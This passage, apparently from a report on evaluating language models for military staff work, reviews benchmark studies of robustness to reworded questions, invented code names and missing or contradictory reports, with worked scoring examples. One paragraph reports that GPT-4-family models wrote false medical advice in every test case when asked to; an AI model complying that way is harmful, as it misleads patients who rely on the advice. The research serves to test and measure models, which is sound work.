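| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 75% | 69% |

Lunardi and colleagues tested far more models, 34 in all, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They simulated 1,000 versions of each test, picking one wording of each question at random. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on a typical mixed version, though this count doesn't show how much higher. The other five sets showed the same pattern. On average, a model that saw all six wordings gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for between 15 and 30 per cent of questions.

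A model that gives the same answer every time is not necessarily accurate. Six of the 34 models averaged 24 per cent accuracy on questions with four options, about what a model would score by always choosing the same option. Among the smaller models, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, but above about 15 billion parameters, accuracy rose with consistency.

#### Do model rankings survive?

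A buyer may care less about the exact drop than about whether the best model on clean text is still the best on reworded text. Lunardi and colleagues found that the rankings mostly held. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap places, was above 0.9 on every test set. Romanou and colleagues, however, found that a single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63 per cent of cases.

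The two results are compatible. Thirty-four models make 561 pairs, so even a tau of 0.9 allows about 28 pairs to swap. Most of the others would be unlikely to swap, because the models' average scores ranged from 24 to 87 per cent. With six models, one swap is enough to change the ranking. Romanou and colleagues also again included typing errors and extra punctuation. A headquarters choosing between two strong models with similar clean scores should therefore compare them on reworded items.

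#### Which kinds of rewording matter?

Chataigner and colleagues tested nine open models on five types of paraphrase: prepositions, synonyms, voice, formal style and African American English. Averaged over all five, accuracy barely moved. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 0.12 per cent lower on a test of social bias. But formal style raised its score by 1.9 per cent and synonyms lowered it by 1.6 per cent, so the average hid two opposite effects. (These are relative changes. A fall from 50 to 49 correct answers counts as 2 per cent.)

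The differences were larger within single subjects. Gemma 3 12B lost almost 12 per cent of its accuracy in abstract algebra when the questions changed voice, and gained 5.6 per cent in econometrics when they used synonyms. Both figures need caution because a single subject has far fewer questions than the whole test. The filters also let through more bad paraphrases for voice change than for any other type. The Kell Bridge test should score each type of rewording separately, so that averaging in harmless changes of word order doesn't hide a problem with shorthand.

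#### Are larger models steadier?

Bogavelli and colleagues tested the tasks closest to office work. They started from 420 invented IT problems and had 11 models summarise cases, summarise chats, answer questions from documents and fill in forms. Their robustness score is 1 minus the product of two shares: the share of answers whose content changed and the share of those whose quality also changed. They ran every test five times.

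| Model | Overall score | Same prompt twice | General text changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 2.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 89.4 | 98.3 | 92.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 87.3 | 93.5 | 88.2 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5 | 92.8 | 76.2 | 16.6 |

Ministral 3 8B came third overall, ahead of most of the larger models, while Llama 3.1 8B, the same size, came last. Larger models did better within a single family, but size alone is a poor guide to performance. This matters to armed forces that want a small model on a soldier's own device.

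Ministral's result is less impressive than it looks. Its lead over the 120-billion-parameter model was 2.1 points, which is smaller than the larger model's run-to-run variation of about 2.5 points. Relative to its own baseline, it also lost more than twice as much as GPT-5.2 when the text changed. The "general" category mixes paraphrases with changes to spelling, spacing, punctuation, capitals and tone, so the figures don't isolate the effect of rewording. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, since an improvement counts as a loss of robustness and a model that gives equally poor answers to both versions scores well.

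#### The newest models

Few published results cover rewording for 2026's frontier models. Romanou and colleagues tested two strong models from 2025 on six multiple-choice sets, taking the worst of several kinds of paraphrase for each. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points on average and GPT-5 lost 5.7, though GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more. Claude's figure partly supports the idea that broad training makes wording nearly irrelevant, at least for tidy paraphrases. Both models lost more from changes such as typing errors and odd spacing, with Claude losing 6.5 points and GPT-5 losing 9.3.

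*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests the newer GPT-5.4, but on typing errors rather than rewording. None of these tests used unit shorthand, so a defence ministry will have to measure its effect itself.

### Do the drops come from memorised questions?

Both Navarro Carranza and Lunardi and colleagues suggest leakage as a possible cause, which is plausible because their test questions have been online for years. But Navarro Carranza did not check whether his models had seen the questions. Lunardi and colleagues checked whether the effects were larger on older test sets, which have had more time to leak. They found a weak trend towards larger effects on older sets, but with only six test sets it was not statistically significant.

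Faulty paraphrases that change a question's meaning could produce the same drop. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), four frontier models scored between 88 and 96 per cent on well-formed news questions. On versions with deliberate errors, Grok 4 fell to 70 per cent and GPT-5 to 19 per cent. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), four models performed fairly well under mild and moderate changes, then fell sharply at the level that included questions with impossible premises. A few faulty items can therefore distort a paraphrase test. If 1 rewording in 10 contained an unnoticed error, and the model got 30 per cent of those right instead of 90, the errors alone would lower its score by 6 points, which is as large as most of the drops Navarro Carranza found.

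A paraphrase can also keep the meaning but be harder to read, in which case people should find it harder too. The tester can check this by recording how long the blind readers take and how often they get the answer wrong.

Chance is a weaker explanation for drops of this size. Suppose a model's score on 300 questions fell by 6 points after rewording, with 27 answers going from right to wrong and 9 from wrong to right. If rewording made no difference on average, each of those 36 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 100 tries. Chance is a much better explanation for a one-point drop or a large change in a subject with few questions.

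New questions can help separate these explanations. Suppose two officers each write a version of the same report, both equally clear, and neither version has been online. Either could be called the original, so there is no reason to expect a lower average score on one than on the other. The model may still answer some questions correctly in only one version, and the flip rate measures how often this happens. If scores fall 8 points when public questions are reworded but don't fall when new questions are reworded by the same process, familiarity with the public wording is the likely cause. If scores fall 8 points on both, the tester should check the paraphrases first.

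For a crisis test, a drop in the average score on new questions can still be a real finding. Unit shorthand differs from an equally clear rewording of a sentence, and it probably looks less like the model's training text. If signallers can read the shorthand easily but the model can't, that is a fault in the model.

### When there is no single right answer

Some staff will ask a model for advice, which can't be scored against an answer key. Shrivastava and colleagues studied this case in 2024 with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the results are dated, but the method is still useful. Each model read a briefing on a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait, then wrote the president a short paragraph recommending what to do. At a temperature of 1, the team collected 20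 responses to the same briefing and compared all 190 pairs. They repeated this simulation 20 times for each model.

They compared the responses using BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. A language model first turns each word-piece into a list of numbers, or vector, that depends on the words around it. For texts with vectors **x**₁…**x**ₙ and **y**₁…**y**ₘ, the method finds the closest match for each vector in the other text and averages the similarities in both directions:

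*R* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(**x**ᵢ, **y**ⱼ) and *P* = (1/*m*) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(**x**ᵢ, **y**ⱼ)

BERTScore combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as *F* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The team rescaled *F* to run from about 0 to 1, and their inconsistency score is 1 − *F*, averaged over all pairs.

To help interpret the inconsistency score, the researchers had GPT-4o mini answer general questions and then alter its own answers. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, restructuring the sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or higher as a sign of at least some difference in meaning. In the crisis simulation, all five models scored well above the values for synonyms and restructuring, and GPT-4 was the least consistent.

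In the second half of the paper, the team tested rewording by making 20 equivalent versions of the briefing and setting the temperature to zero. They left out Claude because its provider did not guarantee identical outputs at that setting. The other four models all varied much less than they had at a temperature of 1 with an unchanged briefing. For three of them, rewording caused about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2, and for GPT-4 it caused less. The responses still differed more than the team expected from texts with the same meaning.

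The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that, for most of the models, equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than temperature does. The larger effects come from a different experiment, in which the team changed the conflict, the country the model advised, and whether the model was an adviser or made the final decision. These changes mostly produced about as much inconsistency as temperatures of 0.6 to 0.8. But advice to Greece about Cypriot waters should differ from advice to China about Taiwan, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of rewording.

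The reference values also need care because they come from edited copies of a single text, which keep much of its structure even when the meaning changes. Two people who write the same recommendation independently will choose different words, order and details, so their texts could easily score above 0.25. An important difference could also score too low. The team found that an irrelevant extra sentence affected the score less in longer texts, so one crucial sentence in a long recommendation might also have little effect.

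A consistency score doesn't measure whether advice is good. Two competent staff officers can recommend different plans, and a model that gave the same bad plan every time would score perfectly. In the paper's examples, two GPT-4o responses to reworded briefings scored 0.47, but both recommended high-level talks and reinforcing the naval task force. They differed over details such as non-lethal measures and electronic warfare equipment. Two GPT-4o mini responses to an unchanged briefing at a temperature of 1 scored 0.72, and their recommendations were incompatible, since one called for more ships to ensure overwhelming force and the other for moving the task force further away.

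If rewording alone produces that second kind of difference, the recommendation depends on how a staff officer phrased the request, and the officer normally sees only one of the two answers. A tester can check for this by listing the main decisions before the test, such as whether to reinforce, hold or withdraw, and whether ships may open fire. Two people who don't know which wording produced each response then record what it recommends on each decision. They should also judge separately whether the recommendation is sound, because responses can agree on a bad one.

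## Testing on new terms, code names and acronyms

Anyone who knows the language can still read a reworded report, but a new term, like the engineers' AMBER label, can hide a fact from them completely. Doctrinal jargon, one of the reasons for training TRACLM, changes slowly enough for a model to learn it, but a code name may be only a few hours old.

### Five kinds of unfamiliar term

| Kind of term | Example | Likely mistake |
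|---|---|---|
| New word | "The trellitor is down" | Guessing a meaning from parts of the word |
| Old word with a new sense | AMBER for a 20-tonne limit | Using the ordinary meaning |
| Renamed unit or place | Kell Bridge becomes Crossing Nine | Treating one bridge as two |
| Acronym with several expansions | CP4, for checkpoint or command post | Picking the more common expansion |
| Transliterated name with several spellings | Qusair, Qusayr, Kuseir | Counting one town as three |

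These mistakes depend partly on how software splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Tokens are pieces from a fixed list that the developers drew up before training. A common word is usually one token, while a word that isn't on the list breaks into shorter pieces. "Bridge" might stay whole and "trellitor" might become "tre", "ll" and "itor", which appeared in the training data mostly inside other words. Two spellings of a town's name can split into different pieces, so the model has to have learned that both refer to the same town. An old word with a new sense keeps its usual tokens and the associations the model has learned for them.

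*NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) collects 2,505 English neologisms (new words, or old words with new senses), mostly from 2020 to 2023. Meta's LLaMA models split entirely new terms such as "long covid" into the shortest tokens, averaging 2.36 characters, compared with 2.98 for blends such as "doomscrolling" and 3.24 for old words with new senses. Models gave the fewest correct definitions and translations for old words with new senses, even though these were split the least, often because they used the ordinary meaning. How well known the terms were may explain part of this, since "long covid" was in the news for years.

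The effect of renaming can also depend on the kind of name. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) found that models had more trouble with new place names than with new names for people or organisations, though it tested small models that predate today's chatbots.

For acronyms, the tester should write some reports with enough context to settle the meaning and some without. In "Guards at CP4 are searching every car", CP probably means checkpoint. In "Fuel trucks arrived at CP4", it could mean checkpoint or command post, so a sound answer gives both.

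### Invented terms or real ones

A tester can replace known terms with invented ones or collect real terms that first appeared after the model's training cut-off, the date its training data end.

Invented terms isolate the effect of the word, because the facts and the question stay the same and no model can have learned the term in advance. But the tester must choose words that carry no clue, which rules out famous nonsense words. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) found that a standard Llama 3 8B sometimes used what it had already learned about "wug", a made-up word that linguists have used for decades.

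A familiar ending also gives a model clues about a new term. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about real drugs such as ampicillin, fake drugs whose names had a real ending, such as "dimicillin", and nonsense words such as "dimiglimto". The models treated the fake drugs as real members of a drug class far more often than they did the nonsense words. A military equivalent would be an invented term such as VEXINT, whose ending suggests a branch of intelligence, as in SIGINT (signals intelligence).

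The same swap can show whether a model has learned a real term or works out its meaning from the parts. Let *p*₁ be the probability the model gives to the right definition when the name is real, *p*₂ the probability when only the ending is real, and *p*₃ when the whole word is nonsense. Mo and colleagues' affix score is (*p*₂ − *p*₃)/(*p*₁ − *p*₃), averaged over ten nonsense versions. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the score is 0.75, so the ending alone accounts for three-quarters of the rise in probability from the nonsense word to the real name. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 showed little sign of specific knowledge for 51 to 59 per cent of the drugs, and appeared to rely on the affix for another 12 to 18 per cent.

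Real new terms make a test more realistic than invented ones, but they tend to appear alongside new events. If a model misreads a report about a drone that entered service after the model's training cut-off, the cause could be the unfamiliar name or a lack of other knowledge about the drone.

Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, dated 4,271 Korean neologisms and tested 21 models on words from before and after each model's own cut-off. Here are the average shares of words that the models defined correctly:

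| Models | What the model saw | Before cut-off | After cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 commercial | The word alone | 34.7% | 11.1% |
| 13 commercial | The word in one sentence | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| 8 open | The word alone | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| 8 open | The word in one sentence | 31.4% | 15.3% |

The words from before and after the cut-off differ, so some of the gap may come from the words rather than their dates. Five models that the team compared by year could also define only 13 to 30 per cent of the words from their own cut-off year, so a tester shouldn't assume that a model knows a term just because it slightly predates the cut-off. Colloquial words, half of them blends and abbreviations, were the hardest. Acronyms may be hard too, because they also drop most of the letters that carry the meaning.

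KoAGE and *KoNeoBench* (2026), a smaller Korean set drawn from news articles, both leave out old words with new senses because the date of a new sense is hard to establish. This is a serious gap for defence testing because many code names are ordinary words. Inventing meanings is therefore the practical choice for testing code names. Real terms suit tests on new equipment and organisations, and testers can find some in dated official news, such as that used in SALUTE-Bench.

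Zheng and colleagues combined the two methods. They took 100 real sentences containing a neologism and wrote a second version of each, replacing the neologism with a common word. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and commercial translation services translated 34 to 47 per cent of the originals correctly into Chinese, compared with 67 to 73 per cent of the altered versions. The common words fitted the sentences but weren't synonyms, so the two versions differed in meaning as well as in how familiar the word was. The models are also several generations old.

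### Three runs for each item

Each item needs one run with the familiar term, one with the new term and no definition, and one with the new term and a glossary entry in the prompt.

For this test, the Kell Bridge report also mentions five ambulances. If 12 were the only quantity in the report, a model could answer "12" without knowing what the code name means. The question in every run is "How many fuel trucks crossed Kell Bridge?"

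| Run | What the model sees | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar term | "At 0640 on 14 March, 12 fuel trucks and 5 ambulances crossed Kell Bridge heading north; reported by Patrol B." | 12 |
| New term, no definition | "At 0640 on 14 March, 12 WALNUT and 5 THIMBLE crossed Kell Bridge heading north; reported by Patrol B." | The report does not explain the terms |
| New term, glossary | The same report, plus "WALNUT: fuel truck. THIMBLE: ambulance." | 12 |

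In half of the items, the tester should swap the two definitions and the two familiar terms, making 5 the right answer, so that a model that always picks the first number gains no advantage. The glossary should be about as long as the one staff use, since two entries are much easier to search than two hundred.

Suppose two models give the right number at these rates:

| | Familiar term | New term, no definition | New term, glossary |
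|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 30% | 92% |
| Model B | 94% | 30% | 55% |

Both models lose 64 points when the code name replaces the familiar term. Adding the glossary to the prompt restores 62 of those points for Model A, so almost all of its loss came from missing knowledge, which a headquarters can fix by keeping the glossary current. Model B recovers only 25 points. It loses the other 39 because it fails to use a definition that is in the prompt, so adding more definitions won't help.

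The 30 per cent in the middle column comes from lucky guesses, because nothing in the report indicates which code name means fuel trucks. The answer key still counts those guesses as wrong. If the test used a real acronym that the model could have learned, correct answers in the middle run would measure knowledge instead.

One code name may be easier than another. An older paper, also called *What's in a Name?* (2020), tried 50 random names in each sentence and recorded the best and worst results. Even a handful of code names per item would show whether the choice matters.

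### How well models use a definition

*WinoDict (2022)* was an early version of this design. It compared original words with invented words, with and without definitions, and also gave known words new meanings. On two sets of questions about known words with new meanings, Google's PaLM scored 66.1 and 60.8 per cent. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

The closest recent test is by Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*. They made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and asked multiple-choice questions with and without the definitions. Without them, the models made these errors:

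| Kind of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new sense | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word in its usual sense | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Redefined common words caused the most errors even for one of the strongest current models. The risk is probably greatest when the word's ordinary meaning also fits the sentence. If AMBER has been redefined, "the bridge is AMBER" could still easily be read as "cross with caution", whereas the ordinary meaning of "walnuts" clearly doesn't fit in "12 walnuts crossed the bridge".

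Giving DeepSeek the definition of the term raised its accuracy from 69.9 to 96.6 per cent. When the model wrote its own explanation without seeing the source, its accuracy was only 70.8 per cent, because the explanations corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 right ones wrong. Telling a model to explain unfamiliar terms before it answers therefore helps much less than giving it a glossary.

Definitions helped much less in real commercial contracts, where GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy rose from 78.7 to 84.0 per cent. About half of the original errors remained, and 83 right answers became wrong. Faults in the test may explain some of these errors. Two other models checked 20 of the contract questions against the sources, and both supported the answer key on only 13.

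Wu and Xiao also used 1,244 human-written items in which the prompt itself gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in digital logic. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rejected a prompt's unusual definition of a logic gate and used the textbook one. The three models tested got six, six and five of the seven redefinition items right, but seven items are too few to show how often the failure occurs.

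In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from passages that a search finds in a document store, and the search may miss the glossary. In Wu and Xiao's contract experiments, only 29 to 44 per cent of the retrieved sets of passages contained the relevant definition. Anyone testing a RAG system should therefore do the glossary run twice, once with the entry in the prompt and once with it only in the document store.

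#### When both names are known

A renamed place causes a different problem if the model knows both names but doesn't connect them. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, tested this problem with drugs, replacing generic names with brand names in 726 medical exam questions. Two physicians removed questions in which the swap caused an error or ambiguity. Accuracy fell by 4 per cent on average, and Llama 3 70B dropped from 76.6 to 69.7 per cent. Yet when asked directly, the larger models matched brand and generic names more than 97 per cent of the time.

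Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised exam questions, because most of the questions from one of their two sources appear in a public collection of training text. Memorisation does not fully explain the drop in scores, which was larger on questions from the other source, where the overlap was much smaller. The models may have recalled memorised answers when given the brand-name versions, which would have hidden part of the drop.

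A follow-up by the same group, *When helpfulness backfires*, asked models to write false medical advice that made sense only if a brand and its generic were different drugs. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied in all 50 cases. This may reflect a tendency to follow instructions more than a failure to detect the error, but in either case the models did not use information they had. Besides asking "What is the new name of Kell Bridge?", the test therefore needs a question that the model can answer only by combining a report that uses the old name with one that uses the new name.

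### Counting false expansions

Testers should look for models that state a wrong meaning for a term as fact. In NEO-BENCH, a model described an "angel shot" as a cocktail of whiskey and cream, but it is a code phrase that customers use to tell a bartender they are in danger. If a patrol uses WALNUT to mean fuel trucks and the model writes "12 ambulances", a staff officer has no reason to check. If the model instead writes "the report does not explain WALNUT", the officer is prompted to call the patrol.

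Answers to the run without a definition therefore need at least three categories:

| Answer about WALNUT | Category |
|---|---|
| "The report does not say what WALNUT means." | Abstention |
| "Possibly fuel trucks, but the report does not say." | Marked guess |
| "WALNUT means ambulances." | False expansion |

The false expansion rate is the number of false expansions divided by the number of items whose meaning a careful reader could not recover. The abstention rate has the same denominator. An answer of "12" doesn't show how the model interpreted WALNUT, so the tester should also ask what the word means. This question should be asked in a separate session because it could hint that the meaning is missing. The tester should also count abstentions in the other two runs, because a model that always abstains would get a perfect score in this one.

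KoAGE counts an abstention as wrong, so its accuracy score of 11.1 per cent doesn't show whether the models admitted they didn't know the remaining words or made up definitions. Thota and colleagues separate the two by giving credit for pointing out missing information and recording unsupported assumptions as their own type of error. *MA-Bench* weighs critical omissions and harmful content in military plans differently, and a defence test could likewise penalise a false expansion more than an abstention. The people who will use the answers should set the penalties before the test.

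Checking acronym answers against a list of accepted expansions is safer than using a judge model. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models sometimes reject correct definitions of technical terms.

Asking a model the same question several times won't reliably expose false expansions. Wu and Xiao took 229 questions that DeepSeek V4 Flash had answered wrongly and sampled ten more answers to each. On 93 of them, all ten repeated the same wrong answer. The model's stated confidence was no better as a warning. For redefined common words, a wrong answer had a 46 per cent chance of carrying lower confidence than a right one, while random scores would give 50 per cent. A simple program outside the model can do better with code names written in capitals. It can compare each one with the current glossary and flag any that are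 missing before the model reads the report, but it would miss a code name typed in lower case.

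## Testing on missing and contradictory reports

A glossary that explains WALNUT won't help a model find a number that the patrol never sent. When facts are missing or reports disagree, the correct answer often changes too, so a lower score may mean only that fewer questions still have an answer. This makes these scores harder to interpret than scores on reworded text.

### Deleting facts and adding conflicts

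To delete facts at a set rate, the tester first lists every fact in the report and marks each place where it appears. In the Kell Bridge report, one sentence gives the number of trucks, their direction and the time, so deleting whole sentences would remove all three or none. Cutting phrases lets the tester remove only the number, leaving "At 0640 on 14 March, fuel trucks crossed Kell Bridge heading north; reported by Patrol B."

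A longer report with 20 facts loses four at a deletion rate of 20 per cent and eight at 40 per cent. The tester should shuffle a list of the facts once and always delete from the top, so that the 40 per cent version lacks everything the 20 per cent version lacks. If each version used a separate random draw, a model might score higher at 40 per cent only because that draw spared the useful facts. Repeating the test with several shuffles shows how much the result depends on which facts are deleted.

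The deletion rate alone doesn't show how many questions have become unanswerable. Suppose a program deletes each sentence with probability *r*, and an answer needs *m* facts, each stated in *c* separate sentences. The answer survives with probability (1 − *r*ᶜ)ᵐ:

| What the answer needs | 20% deleted | 40% deleted | 60% deleted | 80% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, stated once | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
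| One fact, stated twice | 96% | 84% | 64% | 36% |
| Three facts, each stated once | 51% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

For conflicts, the tester must also decide whether to replace a fact or add a rival to it. The two methods test different skills:

| Change to the Kell Bridge report | What the model sees | Correct answer to "How many trucks?" |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the number | "20 fuel trucks" and nothing else | 20 |
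| Add a rival report | The clean report, plus "Patrol C counted 20 fuel trucks at 0640." | The reports disagree: 12 or 20 |
| Add a correction | The clean report, plus "Correction from Patrol B: 20 trucks, not 12." | 20 |

Replacing a number creates a visible conflict only if the old number still appears elsewhere in the input. When reports conflict, the tester should vary their order so that it doesn't skew the results of a model that always trusts the latest message.

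Random deletion makes every sentence equally likely to go missing, but real reporting chains probably lose information less evenly. A patrol under fire may stop sending, so headquarters loses all reports from where the fighting is while routine fuel reports keep arriving from elsewhere. An officer who shortens a report cuts whatever seems minor. Contradictions between reports also have causes, such as an early estimate that keeps circulating after it has been corrected. Two reports may agree only because both repeat the same patrol's account.

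No published study appears to have measured how often each of these happens in military traffic. Exercises could provide this data, because the umpires know what took place and can compare it with what reached headquarters. Meanwhile, a tester can delete reports by unit and by time as well as at random, for example by removing every report from one company or everything sent after 0600.

### What WARBENCH measured

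In WARBENCH, the most direct military test, the model drafts a plan for an engagement based on a real conflict since 1945, with the names removed. One scenario puts the model in command of government troops besieged in a capital. Rebels hold a six-storey building above the supply road, and a hospital sheltering more than 800 people stands just behind the building. The troops have no water and only 18 tank rounds left.

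Three judge models mark each plan out of ten, with up to three points each for choosing targets and allocating forces, and up to two each for timing and protecting the tested model's own troops. Dividing by ten gives a decision quality score between 0 and 1.

Li and colleagues removed 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the sentences, and in separate runs contradicted the same shares of the data points. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 on the complete scenarios, 0.82 with 20 per cent of the sentences missing, 0.74 with 40 per cent missing and 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. Contradictions lowered its score more, to 0.48 at 40 per cent. At the same level of contradiction, Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, fell from 0.17 to 0.06, which is fewer points than Claude Opus 4.6 lost but a larger share of its score.

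The paper's conclusion describes a "catastrophic performance collapse under 40% information degradation". This matches the results for contradictions, which lowered Claude's score by 43 per cent, but not for omissions, which lowered it by only 12 per cent at the 40 per cent level. According to the paper's results section, the large drop from missing sentences came between 40 and 60 per cent.

#### Is the steep fall a failure of the model?

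Li and colleagues interpret the shape of the curve as evidence of a threshold beyond which models can no longer form a coherent plan, but simple loss of facts could produce a similar shape. Claude kept 98, 88 and 62 per cent of its original score at the first three levels. If every fact a plan needed appeared in two sentences, random deletion at those levels would leave 96, 84 and 64 per cent of the facts. The match may be a coincidence, since nobody has counted how often the scenarios repeat their facts. The calculation still shows that a curve can steepen without any change in how well the model uses the remaining facts.

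The rubric awards full marks for targets only if the plan identifies "all priority targets", and the paper describes no adjustment for scenarios missing the sentences that name them. The rubric also gives no points for asking for information or stating that some is missing. Li and colleagues criticise the models for not requesting clarification, but a model that did so instead of planning would have scored worse. The sample prompt also instructs the model to write a "detailed, specific" plan.

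It is also unclear whether the contradictory runs added conflicting reports to the original data points or replaced data points with them, because the paper describes both. If the original figures were removed, a model could answer correctly from the text it was given and still lose marks. The paper observes that models tend to pick one line of intelligence and ignore the other, which suggests that both versions were visible at least some of the time.

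#### Falling back on troop counts

Li and colleagues noticed that when more than 40 per cent of the sentences were missing, models often relied on the simplest figures available. If a report had lost details of the terrain and the position of civilians but still gave troop numbers, a plan might do little more than compare the size of the two sides. A commander could easily miss this because the plan would still be worded confidently.

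The observation comes from reading outputs, and the paper doesn't count how often it happened or compare it with the complete scenarios. Models can also neglect facts they are given. In a sample plan for the besieged capital, DeepSeek-V3.2 noted that a dust storm had grounded the helicopters, but then relied on the rebels believing the helicopters were about to attack.

To test whether a model relies more on troop numbers when other information is missing, a tester could change only those numbers, both in the complete scenario and in the version without terrain. If doubling the enemy force changes the recommendation far more often in the version without terrain, the model does rely more on them. Planners should do the same exercise for comparison, since relying more on numbers may be reasonable when there is little other information.

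#### Judges and masks

The three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the nine models tested, so each graded its own plans. Because the final score is the average of the three judges' scores, Claude's would rise by 0.03 if it overrated its own plans by 0.09. That could change a close ranking, but it would not change the measured drop in Claude's score from complete to degraded reports if Claude overrated both sets of plans equally. A more serious gap is that Li and colleagues checked the judges against human experts only on legal checklists, using 27 scenarios, and not on decision quality.

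All nine models received reports with the same sentences deleted, which makes the comparison between them fair. But the paper reports no repeat of the test with different deletions, so it doesn't show how much the scores depend on which sentences were deleted. Averaging over 136 scenarios reduces that dependence but doesn't eliminate it.

Using real history adds another risk, because a model may be able to fill in the deleted facts about a battle from its training data. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models could reproduce from an opening passage. They could apply their stricter statistical check only to the open models, since it needs probabilities that the commercial ones don't provide.

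#### Small and compressed models

WARBENCH also tested three models small enough to run on a laptop, in each case with complete scenarios. Quantization shrinks a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits, which saves memory but loses precision. The table gives decision quality, followed by the share of legal constraints that the plans respected:

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
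| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22, 35.0% | 0.18, 23.5% | 0.12, 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19, 38.5% | 0.18, 27.0% | 0.15, 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17, 31.0% | 0.15, 19.0% | 0.10, 7.5% |

By comparison, Claude respected 92 per cent of the constraints. Li and colleagues describe a sudden collapse at 4 bits. Decision quality did fall more in the second step than the first, but legal compliance fell by about 12 points in each step, which looks more like a steady decline.

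The small models took 27 to 31 seconds per plan at 16 bits and 17 to 20 seconds at 4 bits. Even at 4 bits, they met the paper's five-second limit in fewer than 15 per cent of scenarios, though few staff need a whole plan that quickly.

The experiment doesn't show how compression and missing information together affect a model, which matters for a device that has to work when the network fails. A defence ministry should run the degraded items on the compressed version it intends to issue, because a result from the full-precision model may not apply to it. Two of the three models date from 2024, and none had military training, so a newer or fine-tuned small model could do better.

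### The ceiling after deletion

Suppose a test has 100 questions and deletion leaves 70 of them with a recoverable answer. A model that never guesses can then score at most 70 per cent on the original answer key. If it scores 60 per cent, it missed 10 questions it could have answered, and the other 30 it missed had no recoverable answer.

Even those 10 points may not all come from the damage. If the model had already missed seven of the same 70 questions on the clean report, the deletion caused only three more errors on them. Suppose it had also missed three of the other 30 questions on the clean report, giving it a clean score of 90 per cent. Its accuracy then fell by 30 points, 27 because the answers were deleted and three because it read the remaining text less well.

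The old key also hides large differences in behaviour. All three of these models score 60 per cent on it:

| | Right on the 70 recoverable questions | Behaviour on the other 30 | Score with a new key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | Abstains every time | 90% |
| Model B | 60 | Guesses wrongly every time | 60% |
| Model C | 50 | Guesses every time, 10 by luck match the old answer | 50% |

The new answer key gives credit for abstaining when the reports no longer contain the answer, and no credit for a lucky guess. Testers should report scores for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, because the combined score changes with the share of unanswerable questions.

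WARBENCH plans can't be sorted into groups as short answers can, but the same problem applies. Claude's score of 0.52 at 60 per cent deletion would be poor if a good planner could score 0.80 from the same sentences, but excellent if the planner could score only 0.55. Finding the highest achievable score would require people to write plans from the reduced scenarios, and the paper reports no such comparison.

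### Planning from incomplete packets

*MA-Bench*, released in October 2026, avoids the problem of an outdated answer key because its experts wrote the requirements for packets that were already incomplete. It tests mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out its tasks, limits, risks and unknowns before proposing a plan. Each of the ten packets contains ten to twelve invented documents about a crisis in a real place. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures don't match, and the model can earn marks for recognising this. The prompt tells it to state any gap or record a clearly labelled assumption.

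The 1,257 requirements are pass or fail. Positive ones describe something the brief should contain and carry weights of 9, 5 or 2. Negative ones describe a mistake it should avoid, with penalties of 9 or 5. The weighted score is

*S* = (weights of positive requirements met − penalties for mistakes made) / (total weight of positive requirements).

A brief that meets two requirements weighted 9 and 5, misses one weighted 2 and makes no listed mistake therefore scores 14/16, or 0.875.

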